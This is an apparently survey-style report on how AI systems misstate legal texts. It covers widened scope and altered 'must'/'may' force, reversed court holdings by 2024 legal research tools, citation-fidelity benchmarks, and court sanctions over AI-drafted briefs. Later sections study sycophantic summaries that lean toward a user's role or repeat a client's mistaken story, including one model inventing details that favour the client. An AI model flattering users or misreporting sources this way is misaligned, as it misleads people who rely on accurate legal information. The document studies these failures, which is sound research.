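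Some of these errors come from missing text, since Claude Sonnet 5 had opened only 2% of the pages it cited. But when Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents, its share fell only from 61% to 51%. Adding an instruction to match claims to the evidence lowered it to 25%, so instructions about accuracy don't always backfire as happened in 2025. These percentages show that current models still claim more than their sources support, but not whether models have improved since 2025, because writing a report from many documents is a different task from summarizing one.

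### From findings to rules

The drafter of a legal rule usually starts with a general statement and then narrows it, whereas a scientific finding starts with the people studied and leaves open how far it extends beyond them. This difference affects each of the three signs.

A summary widens a rule when it drops the words that limit who or what the rule covers. If a statute binds "an employer with 50 or more employees", a summary that says "employers" makes the same kind of error as one that turns a 26-week result into a general one. A generic plural doesn't always widen a rule, because "a landlord must return a tenant's deposit" already covers every landlord, and so does "landlords must return deposits". A coder would therefore have to compare the classes named in the two texts instead of looking for a missing "some" or "many".

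Judgments are closer to scientific findings, because a court decides on particular facts. In the invented case of Lowe and Reid, the court held that text messages are not written notice and left open whether letters sent by email are. Summarizing this as "electronic messages are not written notice" would extend the holding to those letters.

Checking for a change of tense helps little with statutes, which are mostly written in the present tense already. In summaries of judgments, a change of tense can turn a finding about one landlord into a statement about landlords in general. It can also hide that a rule has expired, as in STARA's answer about Michigan's unemployment benefits.

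The sign for recommendations would flag almost every statute, because statutes tell people what to do. The legal counterpart is a change in normative force, which can make a rule stronger or weaker and has more than two possible values.

The percentages from science can't serve as estimates for law. GPT-4 Turbo, given the simple prompt, changed past tense to present in 41 of 200 summaries, and most of those changes would have no equivalent in a statute. But models probably also leave out limiting words when they summarize law. Le's students found exceptions missing from explanations of Vietnamese law, which supports this.

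A matching legal experiment would start with provisions in which lawyers had marked whom the rule binds, what it covers, when it applies and how strongly it binds. Coders would check each of these in the summary without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and would count narrowing as well as widening. The human summaries would need to come from lawyers writing for the public, since the models are doing the same job. Some provisions should come in pairs that differ only in one limiting phrase, so that identical summaries would show that the model had lost the phrase.

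### Texts built to provoke errors

Researchers can also write their own source texts, so that they know where every limit is. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, did this for finance. The researchers, who work at the bank BNY, had a language model write passages of about 500 words on invented companies and events, each designed to provoke one kind of error in a summary. Three of the ten kinds are close to the problems of legal texts:

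- Flipped negations: the passage contains two or three negative statements with critical meaning. The instructions were to bury them in subordinate clauses and to use double negatives and words such as "except", "excluding" and "unless".
- Dropped qualifiers: at least four or five important claims depend on wording such as "subject to regulatory approval", so that losing the wording turns a possible event into a definite one.
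- Overgeneralisation: every claim has a narrow scope, such as a region, a period or a type of client. In the example given, use of digital advice tools rose 12% among retail clients in one region in one quarter, and the likely faulty summary is "digital advisory adoption rose 12%".

The test also included easy passages with no traps. Pawar and colleagues don't report how often the traps led models into errors, because they study how to detect faulty summaries without looking at the source. That rate would in any case reflect unusually difficult texts.

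A common way to detect faulty summaries is to ask a model the same thing several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This worked poorly in the researchers' tests. They took ten answers for each passage and grouped them by meaning. Where they had labelled the summary as faulty, all ten answers fell into one group 99% of the time, and the standard disagreement score did no better than chance. However, the grouping relied on overall similarity, so it could easily have put a summary that kept "subject to regulatory approval" together with one that dropped it. The model therefore may not have repeated the same error ten times, but the check would still have given no warning in those cases.

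### "Must", "may" and "should"

The verb often sets a rule's normative force: "must" imposes a duty, "may" gives permission and "may not" forbids. "Need not" removes a duty without forbidding the act, and "should" normally only recommends. Three one-word changes to the deposit rule show what is at stake:

| Situation | Correct statement | Faulty summary | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
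| Ordinary flat, no rent owed | The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days | "should return" | A landlord who pays late has broken no rule |
| Rent owed, notice given | The landlord may keep the deposit longer | "must keep" | The landlord is not allowed to pay promptly |
| Rent owed, notice given | The landlord need not return it within 30 days | "may not return" | The same, if the reader takes "may not" in its legal sense |

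In the earlier example of 100 tenants, changing "must" to "should" would hide the right of all 78 who have one. Changing "may" to "must" affects the 12 who owe rent and had notice, and could mislead a landlord who was willing to return the money.

The second and third changes are easy to make because the provision doesn't contain the word "may". It lifts the duty with "unless", and the reader has to infer that the landlord then has a choice. A model that writes this out as a full sentence has to supply the verb. "May not" is also risky because in everyday English it can also mean "might not".

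A summary can also turn advice into a duty. Suppose a housing authority's guide says tenants should photograph the flat before they move out, and a summary says they must. A tenant without photographs may then think the deposit is lost and never ask for it.

It is unclear whether models more often strengthen or weaken a rule's force. Le's nine error types did not include a change of force. The closest figures are Peters and Chin-Yee's counts from 800 summaries by the four older models with the simple prompt. The models turned a description into a recommendation 19 times and a recommendation into a description 30 times. Advice drawn from a study is not a legal duty, but there is no sign in these counts of a general tendency towards stronger language.

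In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) found that AI used words of obligation less often than people did in all four main comparisons. They counted seven expressions, including "must", "should", "have to" and "need to", in writing in general, not in summaries. The gap was smallest in news-style narrative, at 13.5 uses per 10,000 words for people and 9.9 for AI, and largest in school essays, at 52.9 and 25.3. Most of the AI text came from GPT-4o and earlier versions of ChatGPT, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same gap in fiction.

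However, AI and people differed in how often they used individual words. Averaged over the news-style texts and a collection of questions and answers, AI used "have to" less often than people did (1.7 times per 10,000 words vs. 5.3), and also "should" (4.6 vs. 6.1). It used "must" more often (3.4 vs. 2.5), and also "need to" (5.3 vs. 4.4). Hart and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the formal writing in the models' training data.

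If models follow the same patterns when they summarise, they might favour "must" over "should", which is the opposite of softening a duty into advice. But a model summarising a statute is given the drafter's verb, and Hart and colleagues caution that legal writing may show different patterns. They also did not count "may" on its own, so their figures can't show whether models turn permissions into duties.

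## How court decisions are misreported or reversed

A judgment includes the views of several people who disagree, and it may explain the losing view at length before rejecting it. In the invented case of Lowe and Reid, the landlord and the trial judge took the view that a text message is written notice, but the appeal court rejected it. A summary can repeat that view almost word for word as the appeal court's own, and so report the opposite of what the court held.

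A model may be asked to summarize a judgment the user supplies, or to answer a legal question, which requires finding and choosing relevant cases before describing them in a research answer. Most of the evidence on misreported holdings comes from research answers. Errors there can come from a bad search, so the error rates don't apply to summaries of a supplied judgment, where the model only has to read the text correctly.

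### Four routes to a wrong holding

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools at Stanford in the spring of 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). The products may have changed in the more than two years since then, but the published errors are still the best collection of examples.

AI summaries can misreport a decision by presenting a party's argument as the court's view. Judgments often introduce a lawyer's argument with a few words such as "Mr Lowe submits that", and without those words the argument reads as law. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court's account of the facts mentioned an announcement by Linden, the company that runs the virtual world Second Life, that it would recognise users' intellectual property in what they made there. An answer from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrongly said that the court had recognised those rights.

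Another error is to mistake a lower court's ruling for the final one. An appeal judgment has to explain the decision under appeal, even if it then overturns it. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, an Alaskan trial judge had ruled that public policy barred damages for the emotional harm of a misdiagnosis without physical injury. The state's Supreme Court reversed the ruling and let the question go to a jury. Westlaw's tool presented the trial judge's position as the Supreme Court's. Both rulings can also come from the same court. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a case about interest on clients' money, and a larger group of the court's judges later overruled it. The tool gave the panel's holding as the Ninth Circuit's.

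A summary can also present a dissent as the majority opinion. Suppose the appeal court in Lowe and Reid had split two to one, and the third judge had written: "A text message is writing. The tenant had notice." This would read like a ruling. Only the heading would show that it was a dissent, and a system that splits judgments into passages can separate the heading from the text. The danger is plausible, but none of the 20 examples in Magesh and colleagues' tables involves this mistake. In the nearest case, a user of Ask Practical Law AI, another of the tools, wrongly believed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool accepted the premise and added more false information about the case.

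The fourth route is to turn a narrow ruling into a general one, and one of Westlaw's answers combined this with two other mistakes. In *Haymond*, the US Supreme Court held, without a majority opinion, that one application of one subsection of a sentencing statute was unconstitutional. In a later case, *Winter Rose Old Rock*, the Tenth Circuit distinguished *Haymond* and rejected a defendant's argument that the statute was unconstitutional. According to Westlaw's tool, however, the Tenth Circuit had recognised in that case that the whole section was unconstitutional. This answer presented the losing party's argument as a ruling, attributed it to the wrong court and extended it far beyond what the Supreme Court decided.

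A judgment also quotes the law it is reviewing. In an answer to a user, Lexis+ AI described sleeping or camping on state-owned land without permission as a crime in Missouri, citing the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down.

### How often the research tools of 2024 were wrong

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. They also put the questions to GPT-4, without search. Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not choose them based on the answers. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had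 not seen the first marks, agreed with 85% of them on a sample of 48.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions, Westlaw's tool to about 42%, and Ask Practical Law AI, which mostly refused to answer or gave no source, to 19%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, but the direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

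LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider a false description of a real case potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because the reader has to read and understand the real case to find the error.

Two of their headings match the routes above. "Misunderstanding holdings" covers answers that misstate what a court decided, and "distinguishing between legal actors" covers answers that confuse a party with the court. Four of the ten Westlaw examples state the opposite of the holding. In *Robers v. United States*, for instance, the Supreme Court held that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not got back any part of the property it lost, because that property was the money. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers* for the view that the lender has got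 back part of it.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate kinds of error, and they don't report how many answers reversed a holding. Their closest data is on the causes of hallucinations. Reasoning errors, where the tool drew the wrong conclusion from its material, contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, and poor retrieval contributed to 20%. For Lexis+ AI, reasoning errors contributed to 28% and poor retrieval to 47%. An answer could have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them because they couldn't see inside the products. Still, it seems that Westlaw's tool often had a useful document and misread it. The researchers also wrote the questions to be hard, so the rates don't represent everyday research.

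In the later test by Afane and colleagues, Lexis+ AI and a different Westlaw product still made many errors. The questions were about unemployment statutes rather than court decisions, so the test can't show whether commercial tools now read holdings better than they did in 2024.

### Scoring each citation three times

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from China, checks how a report uses each case and statute it cites. Seven systems wrote long research reports on 72 legal questions. The researchers started from 13,622 research documents and kept those that cited at least one case and at least five statutes or similar rules. Every system received the question and a list of subtopics to cover. Three were general models without search (GPT-5, DeepSeek and Qwen36 Plus), two were "deep research" systems that search in several steps before writing (Deli DR and Qwen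 DR), and two were legal products (Deli LegalAI and Farui).

Each citation gets three scores between 0 and 1:

- Existence: can the source be found? Deli DR cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" that the researchers could not trace to any real legal text.
- Fidelity: does the report describe the source correctly, including its conditions, exceptions and holdings?
- Applicability: does the source support the claim it is cited for? Qwen DR argued that the ordinary right to revoke a gift does not cover a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement. It cited a real article of the Contract Law, which lets donors revoke gifts before the property passes and contains no exception for divorce.

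Li and colleagues then multiply the scores and average the products:

citation score = existence × fidelity × applicability

trust = average citation score across the report

A citation's score is the product of its parts, so it can't be higher than the lowest part. If a case is real, but the report omits something important from it and it only partly supports the claim, the citation scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the report reverses a real case's holding, the citation scores 0 however applicable the case is, the same as if the case didn't exist.

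A separate score, support, measures how much legal authority the report provides, without checking whether the report uses it correctly. The results were:

| System | Support | Trust | Average fidelity per report | Cases cited | Fidelity for cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.75 |
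| Deli DR | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 22 | 0.75 |
| Deli LegalAI | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Qwen36 Plus | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Qwen DR | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 158 | 0.80 |

Farui's first place in trust score means little, because a report without any citations automatically scores 1. Farui's reports contained little legal authority and covered less than half of what the tasks required. Qwen DR cited the most legal authority but used it least reliably. It was also the only system that cited enough cases for its case score to be meaningful.

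A language model assigned the fidelity and applicability scores. On a sample of 65 fidelity judgments about cases, a legal expert chose the same label as the model 88% of the time and a label worth the same score 97% of the time. That is good agreement for this kind of work, though the expert had helped write the rules the model followed.

### A rejected argument reported as the ruling

One of Qwen DR's reports cites a real appeal judgment about a family property agreement. Clause 3 of the agreement transferred a right to use land. One party, Zhu Jinhui, argued that this clause was a gift contract and tried to revoke the gift. The court refused, reasoning that clause 3 was part of a larger family arrangement and couldn't be read on its own as a gift. It also reasoned that a gift must be made without getting anything in return, and this transfer was not.

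Qwen DR's report stated that the court had treated the arrangement as a gift contract, not as an internal agreement about marital property. Zhu made that argument, and the report wrongly attributed it to the court.

Li and colleagues point to the case's label, "gift contract dispute", which may have helped to mislead the system. The label gives the type of dispute, not its result. A reader who looked up the case number would find a real judgment about family property with "gift contract" in its description, and could easily take that as confirmation.

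If the clause were a gift, the donor could generally revoke it until the property passed. Someone in a similar position who relied on Qwen DR's report might therefore try to take back land that the court's actual reasoning would require them to hand over.

### Why average fidelity still looks high

The system that made this mistake has an average fidelity of 0.92, and the other six score between 0.93 and 0.96. These scores would be high even if errors of this kind were fairly common, so they are only weak evidence that such errors are rare.

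Only 199 of the 4,758 scored citations in the seven systems' reports, about 4%, are to court decisions. The rest are to statutes, official interpretations and similar texts, which the systems described well. Qwen DR cited the most cases, 158, but even if it had misreported all of them, the average over all its citations would still be about 0.85.

Averaging also gives a single serious error little weight. Qwen DR made about 19 citations per report, so a report that stated one holding backwards and had 18 perfect descriptions would score 0.95 for fidelity.

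The scoring is also lenient. A description that leaves out something minor scores a full 1, and one that leaves out something important scores 0.5. When the researchers could not find a source to compare the description with, the scoring rules set fidelity to 1. GPT-5 has a perfect fidelity score for cases because it cited one case and the researchers could not find it. For Qwen DR, 37 of the 158 cases were unmatched. If all 37 received the automatic 1, the 121 cases that could be checked averaged about 0.74, compared with 0.96 for its statutes.

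Weighting reports equally can also hide errors. Farui's existence score is 0.94 when each report counts equally but 0.66 when each of its 360 citations counts equally, presumably because a few reports contained most of the untraceable citations.

Li and colleagues' study shows that reversed holdings occur and that cases are harder than statutes, but it doesn't count reversals separately, so it gives no rate. The rate can't be worked out from the average of 0.74, because omissions also lower that figure. If every faulty description had merely left out something important, about half of all the descriptions would be faulty and none reversed.

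### What happened when the system could search for cases

The small number of cases raises the question of what happens when a system cites more of them. Li and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen36 Plus access to more and more search tools while the tasks and instructions stayed the same:

| Search tools | Support | Trust | Cases cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.315 | 0.774 | 4 |
| Statutes | 0.343 | 0.795 | 2 |
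| Statutes and cases | 0.486 | 0.743 | 146 |
| Statutes, cases and web | 0.420 | 0.744 | 73 |

Searching statutes slightly improved both support and trust. Adding case search raised support from 0.343 to 0.486 but lowered trust from 0.795 to 0.743. Trust is an average, so adding citations lowers it only if the new ones score worse than the old ones. The scores for statutes barely changed between these two settings, so most of the drop probably comes from the cases. Fidelity averaged 0.81 for cases and 0.94 for statutes in the same reports.

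The drop is modest, and with only 72 tasks the uncertainty ranges for the two trust scores overlap slightly. Some of the drop may also not reflect real errors, because a genuine case counts as nonexistent if it is missing from the researchers' databases. About 29 of the 146 cases had no match.

The support score rises with every relevant authority in a report, even one the report misstates. The judgment about clause 3 would have earned Qwen DR credit for support but zero for trust. If developers judge a system by how many authorities it supplies, its score could therefore improve while it gives readers more incorrect accounts of what courts held.

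Case search is still useful to a lawyer who will open every case on the list, and the setting with statutes and cases had the best overall score of the four. The trade-off is worse for someone who relies on the descriptions of the cases. Trust rose to 0.888 when a model revised the reports from this setting using the results of all three checks.

### When the model has the judgment

Some of these errors would probably also occur if the tool were given the judgment to summarise. In *Bragg*, the passage that Westlaw's tool cited shows that the company, not the court, had promised to recognise users' rights, so a better search would not have helped. The Chinese judgment is a less certain example, because Qwen DR may have seen only an extract or a search result.

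There is less direct evidence on judgments supplied to the model. *TriBench-Ko* has 400 items on summaries, covering eight kinds of risk. In this benchmark, A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary that reversed the Korean Supreme Court's ruling on a mortgage. Three Korean attorneys checked the test statements, so the label "false" is reliable. But the eight risks don't include reversed holdings, and the models only judge ready-made summaries. A model that misses a reversal in someone else's summary may well introduce one into its own, but this is an inference that the benchmark doesn't test.

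Other researchers do give models the judgments to work from. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), legally trained annotators rate summaries of Swiss decisions for key facts and legal reasoning, mainly to study whose side the summaries favour. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), annotators grade a model's account of the facts, the judge's reasoning and the outcome separately. Separate grades are useful because a summary can name the right winner but give the wrong reason. For example, "Mr Lowe must return the deposit because he gave no notice of any kind" gets the outcome of Lowe and Reid right but the holding wrong. A landlord who had sent a text message would not learn from it whether the text was sufficient notice.

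None of these studies measured how often a current model reverses the holding when it summarises a complete judgment. The rate could be much lower than in answers to legal research questions, because the model has the whole text and deals with only one case.

### Real cases misdescribed in court

Invented cases have attracted most of the attention in court, but they are comparatively easy to catch because a search for the name finds nothing. The incidents below involve real decisions that were described falsely, and in each one someone has admitted using AI.

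The best-documented example is *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), an order in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reprimanded a government lawyer, Rudy Renfer. The plaintiff was challenging a change to the medicines that a military health programme covers, and wanted to add documents to the official record of that decision. Renfer's brief opposed this and cited three real decisions of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. It described one of them, *Dow AgroSciences*, as affirming a refusal to admit evidence from outside the record. *Dow AgroSciences* was about whether a court could review a fisheries agency's opinion at all, and did not deal with adding to the record.

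Renfer's brief left out the exception in *Ohio Valley*, another of the three. The Fourth Circuit wrote that review is "typically limited" to the record the agency had before it, but that courts have generally been willing to look further in suits under a federal environmental law. The brief quoted the court as saying that review "is limited" to the record, without the word "typically." It also credited the court with rejecting claims that a record must be incomplete, a point that does not appear in the court's discussion of the record.

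The court found that the errors arose because Renfer drafted the brief with a generative AI tool and did not check it. He first blamed the errors on mistakenly filing an unfinished draft, but later testified that he had overwritten his own draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The court's account of his testimony doesn't establish whether the tool had the three opinions to work from, so the incident can't be classed as either a failed summary or a failed search.

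The court also noted that the brief's legal arguments were valid, even though its descriptions of the cases were inaccurate. Someone who checked only the conclusion would have missed the errors.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Delaware Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) addressed a brief that contained both invented citations and false accounts of real cases. The plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged using a generative AI tool to revise the text and filed a corrected version the day after the other side complained. The correction removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, it still cited a real case, *Perconti*, for the idea that the financial interests of company fiduciaries almost always align with those of the company. *Perconti* concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. The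 lawyer had insisted that the authorities were real and supported the arguments. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court later ordered him to pay $2,500.

Judges can make the same mistake. In June 2025 a federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion on the drug company CorMedix's motion to dismiss a lawsuit by investors. In a letter to the judge, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), the company's lawyers pointed out that the opinion had reversed the outcomes of three cases it cited. It reported that the courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. The opinion also attributed quotations to other decisions that do not contain them. Senator Charles Grassley (2025) recounts in a letter to the judge that it also attributed two statements to the defendants that they said nobody had accused them of making.

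The judge, Julien Neals (2025), withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter. He later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission to research the opinion, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake. He did not say whether the three reversed outcomes came from ChatGPT. In its replacement opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2025) denied the company's motion to dismiss, so the result did not depend on the errors. The lawyers wrote three weeks after the first opinion appeared, and by then parties in another New Jersey securities case were already arguing about the same errors.

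## Whether summaries side with the reader

Anyone who checked the judgment could catch the misreported holdings in the previous section. A one-sided summary is harder to catch because every sentence in it can be true. For example, a landlord and a tenant could get accurate summaries of the same deposit provision, each omitting points the other includes.

Readers can tilt a summary in three ways:

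- They ask for one side's view. A landlord's lawyer wants every point in a judgment that supports keeping a deposit.
- They reveal a role or an opinion: "I'm a landlord, and I think a text message counts as notice. Can you summarise this judgment?"
- Their question assumes an answer: "Why can landlords keep the deposit when a tenant owes rent?"

The lawyer knows the summary will be one-sided. The landlord asked for an ordinary summary and will probably think it is fair. Someone who asks why landlords can keep the deposit may not notice they are assuming that landlords can. That assumption is wrong for the 8 tenants in the earlier example who owe rent and had no notice.

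### When tailoring is legitimate

A summary can leave out exceptions to suit its reader without being biased. If a tenant writes that they rent an ordinary flat and owe nothing, the summary can safely leave out the exceptions for holiday lets and rent arrears, because neither can change this tenant's answer. But "I'm a landlord" only suggests which answer the reader would prefer. Every exception could still matter, because the reader hasn't said whether the property is a holiday let, whether the tenant owes rent or whether there was notice.

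*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines an answer as sycophantic when the user expresses a belief, preference or assumption, the model's answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer worse, for instance by leaving out a caveat or a relevant alternative. Politeness and genuine agreement don't count, because they needn't make the answer worse. By this test, the short summary for the tenant with no debts is fine, but one that omits the notice condition because the reader is a landlord is sycophantic.

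The lawyer's request is legitimate too, since arguing one side is part of the job. But a lawyer who never reads the other side's best points will first hear them in court. And if the lawyer saves the summary as "summary of judgment", a colleague who opens the file next month can't tell that it covers only one side.

### 200 Swiss judgments, summarised for different readers

The fullest test of tailored legal summaries is a Swiss study by Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*. They picked 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court at random, half in criminal law and half in private law, all in German. Two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, summarised each decision for four kinds of reader, which produced 1,600 summaries. The prompts, shortened here, were:

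| Reader | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| No role | A summary of the judgment, with no other instruction |
| Judge | An impartial summary: first the facts, then the legal arguments, set out as a syllogism |
| Prosecutor | The same two steps, considering facts for and against the accused |
| Defence lawyer, or lawyer for either party in a private case | First the legal arguments that would help a client in a similar position, then the facts that support them, with answers to the other side's likely counterarguments |

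As a human benchmark, the researchers used expert summaries of the same cases from Swissblawg, a Swiss law blog.

GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did the scoring. They listed the relevant facts in each judgment and labelled each one as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one side. In criminal cases this was the defence, and in private cases it was the party bringing the appeal, which the study calls the plaintiff. Then they checked which facts each summary contained. They repeated all this for the legal reasoning. Two measures follow:

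inclusion rate = facts in the summary ÷ all relevant facts in the judgment

favourability bias = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

Suppose the judgment in Lowe and Reid contains four facts that help the landlord, Lowe, and five that hurt him. A summary that includes three of the four helpful facts and two of the five harmful ones has a bias of 0.75 − 0.40 = +0.35 in his favour. A summary with all nine facts scores 0, but one with only one fact of each kind scores 0.25 − 0.20 = +0.05, so it looks almost as balanced despite leaving out seven facts.

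The measure also gives every fact the same weight. A summary could omit only one of the nine facts, that Lowe gave notice by text message. Its bias would be 1.00 − 0.80 = +0.20, lower than the +0.35 above, but its reader would miss the fact that decided the case.

### How large the lean was

Summaries for advocates included fewer facts than those for judges or for readers with no role, though they weren't shorter. In criminal cases, o1 wrote an average of 670 words for defence lawyers, 380 for judges and 337 with no role. Most of the extra words presumably went to the arguments the prompt requested. The summaries varied in how much of the court's reasoning they included, with no clear pattern.

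The favourability scores for criminal cases are below. A positive score favours the defence.

| Summary for | Facts, scored by GPT-4o | Facts, scored by DeepSeek | Reasoning, scored by GPT-4o | Reasoning, scored by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.047 ± 0.055 | 0.048 ± 0.082 | −0.044 ± 0.052 | −0.061 ± 0.049 |
| Judge | 0.026 ± 0.022 | 0.030 ± 0.034 | −0.071 ± 0.039 | −0.097 ± 0.048 |
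| Prosecutor | 0.001 ± 0.013 | 0.019 ± 0.039 | −0.093 ± 0.048 | −0.105 ± 0.057 |
| Defence lawyer | 0.012 ± 0.022 | 0.041 ± 0.047 | −0.025 ± 0.073 | −0.036 ± 0.057 |
| Blog (human) | 0.012 ± 0.033 | 0.041 ± 0.067 | −0.037 ± 0.045 | −0.062 ± 0.045 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the summaries favour content that suits the assigned role. The scores for facts hardly support this. If a judgment had 25 favourable and 25 unfavourable facts, a summary that included one more favourable fact than unfavourable ones would score 0.04, which is about the higher of the two scores for defence lawyers. Both defence-lawyer scores are smaller than their spread. The blog's summaries, which experts wrote for a general legal readership, got the same two scores. Summaries with no assigned role scored higher than the defence lawyers' summaries under both scoring models.

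The researchers suggest that a summary written with no assigned role may naturally follow the party that is seeking relief or answering charges. Noise would also explain the pattern. The ± figures measure how much the scores varied between versions of the scoring, so they aren't margins of error for the cases. The study gives no significance test for the favourability scores.

The scores for reasoning support the conclusion better. All of them are negative, perhaps because the prosecution won 57% of the criminal cases and a summary has to explain why the losing side lost. But the defence lawyers' summaries scored about 0.07 higher than the prosecutors' with both scoring models. That gap is in the expected direction and a little larger than most of the spreads.

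In private law, the scoring models differed even on which side the facts favoured. GPT-4o scored the summaries for the plaintiff's lawyer at +0.022, and DeepSeek scored them at −0.019. Both scored them slightly higher than the summaries for the opposing lawyer.

A preliminary test in the same study found clearer differences. OpenAI's o3-mini compared o1's summaries with the blog's and scored each of o1's from 0 to 10 for bias, based on what it left out. Summaries for judges averaged 6.5, and those for advocates were about half a point higher, a statistically significant difference. However, the judges' summaries were meant to be impartial, so the scores must reflect a lot besides bias. The prompt also told o3-mini which role each summary was supposed to support, which could have influenced its scores.

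### What the lawyers saw

Three annotators with Swiss legal training read nine summaries for each of 10 cases. They rated the coverage of facts and reasoning from 1 to 7 and judged whether each summary favoured the defence or the plaintiff. They judged that all the summaries o1 wrote for defence lawyers favoured the defence, compared with less than 20% of those it wrote for prosecutors.

The sample is small, and the annotators agreed only moderately on favourability in criminal cases (kappa 0.47) and less in private ones (0.28). Their reliability on the coverage of facts was 0.61, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.22 to 0.90) is too wide to be of much use. Still, a difference between all and less than a fifth is hard to attribute to chance.

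The annotators probably saw a stronger lean than the scoring models because they read the whole text. Two summaries can include the same facts while one presents them neutrally and the other builds a case from them. The inclusion scores can't register that difference. (Scores from language models have other limits too, which the next section covers.)

The study mainly shows that models write one-sided summaries when a prompt requests them. Besides naming a role, the defence lawyer's prompt asked for helpful arguments first, then for the facts behind them. A competent assistant would respond to that with fewer facts and a friendlier tone. The prompts for judges and prosecutors instead asked for balance, and the scores give little sign that those summaries favoured the reader. Testing the effect of the role alone would have required a prompt such as "I'm a defence lawyer. Please summarise the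 judgment."

One of the study's published examples suggests that summaries with no role deserve as much attention. A man whom Switzerland had deported to Serbia learned years later that he had been sentenced to prison in his absence, and asked for more time to object. The court refused because he should have expected a decision and arranged to hear of it. It conceded that the authorities could have told him to leave an address, and that this would have been desirable. The human summary quotes that concession, but neither model's summary with no role mentions it. The remark didn't change the outcome, but it is one of the few things in the judgment that a defence lawyer could use.

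### Taking over the client's story

A reader's view may do more harm when it comes as a story. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DLawBench*, tested whether models accept a client's account of a dispute. Legal annotators took 461 published court decisions, 264 Chinese and 197 American, and wrote down each important fact twice: as the client believes it and as the court found it. A test then runs as follows:

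1. One model plays the client and answers only from the client's version.
2. The model under test plays the lawyer. It can put up to ten questions to the client before it writes a memo analysing the case.
3. A panel of up to three other models compares the interview and the memo with both versions of the facts.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, did best of the 26 models. Its memos covered 84% of the facts, but it scored only 0.583 for handling them correctly, which includes correcting the client's mistakes. It scored 0.541 on the legal issues that the experts had listed. Its legal reasoning score is the average of those two scores, 0.562. It scored 0.934 for claim support.

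The last score is high because it measures whether the interview supports the memo's claims. If a memo repeats a client's mistaken story, the interview fully supports it, but the memo can still be wrong about the case.

In a memo on one performance-pay dispute, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and scored a perfect 1.000 for claim support, but it scored 0.100 for handling the facts and 0 for the legal issues. The client thought the employer had underpaid wages, and Claude analysed the case on that basis. It should first have asked whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus.

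Zhang and colleagues treat this combination of wide coverage and poor handling of the facts as a sign of sycophancy. But a model may also leave a client's mistake uncorrected because it never learned the fact that would expose the mistake, or because it doesn't know the law. The benchmark's scores can't separate these causes because the client never starts from the court's version or from no opinion.

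The results for different kinds of client suggest that the errors came mainly from missing information. Each simulated client appeared in four styles, with the same beliefs in each. Models did worst with deferential or withdrawn clients. Argumentative clients, who challenged the lawyer, lowered performance much less. If the models had mainly been giving in to pressure, they should have made the most errors with argumentative clients.

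A summary can still favour the client when information is missing. In a dispute over an online report, a withdrawn client gave short, evasive answers, and Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with details that strengthened the client's case. For example, its memo treated the report as fabricated, although the interview hadn't established this.

These memos were written after interviews, and the models never saw the court's record. Someone who wants a summary of a lease normally supplies the lease, so 0.562 doesn't measure how often document summaries are wrong. The nearest everyday case is a user who describes a quarrel with a landlord at length and then uploads the lease, but whether the story would affect the summary is a separate question.

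### How a reader's view could enter a summary

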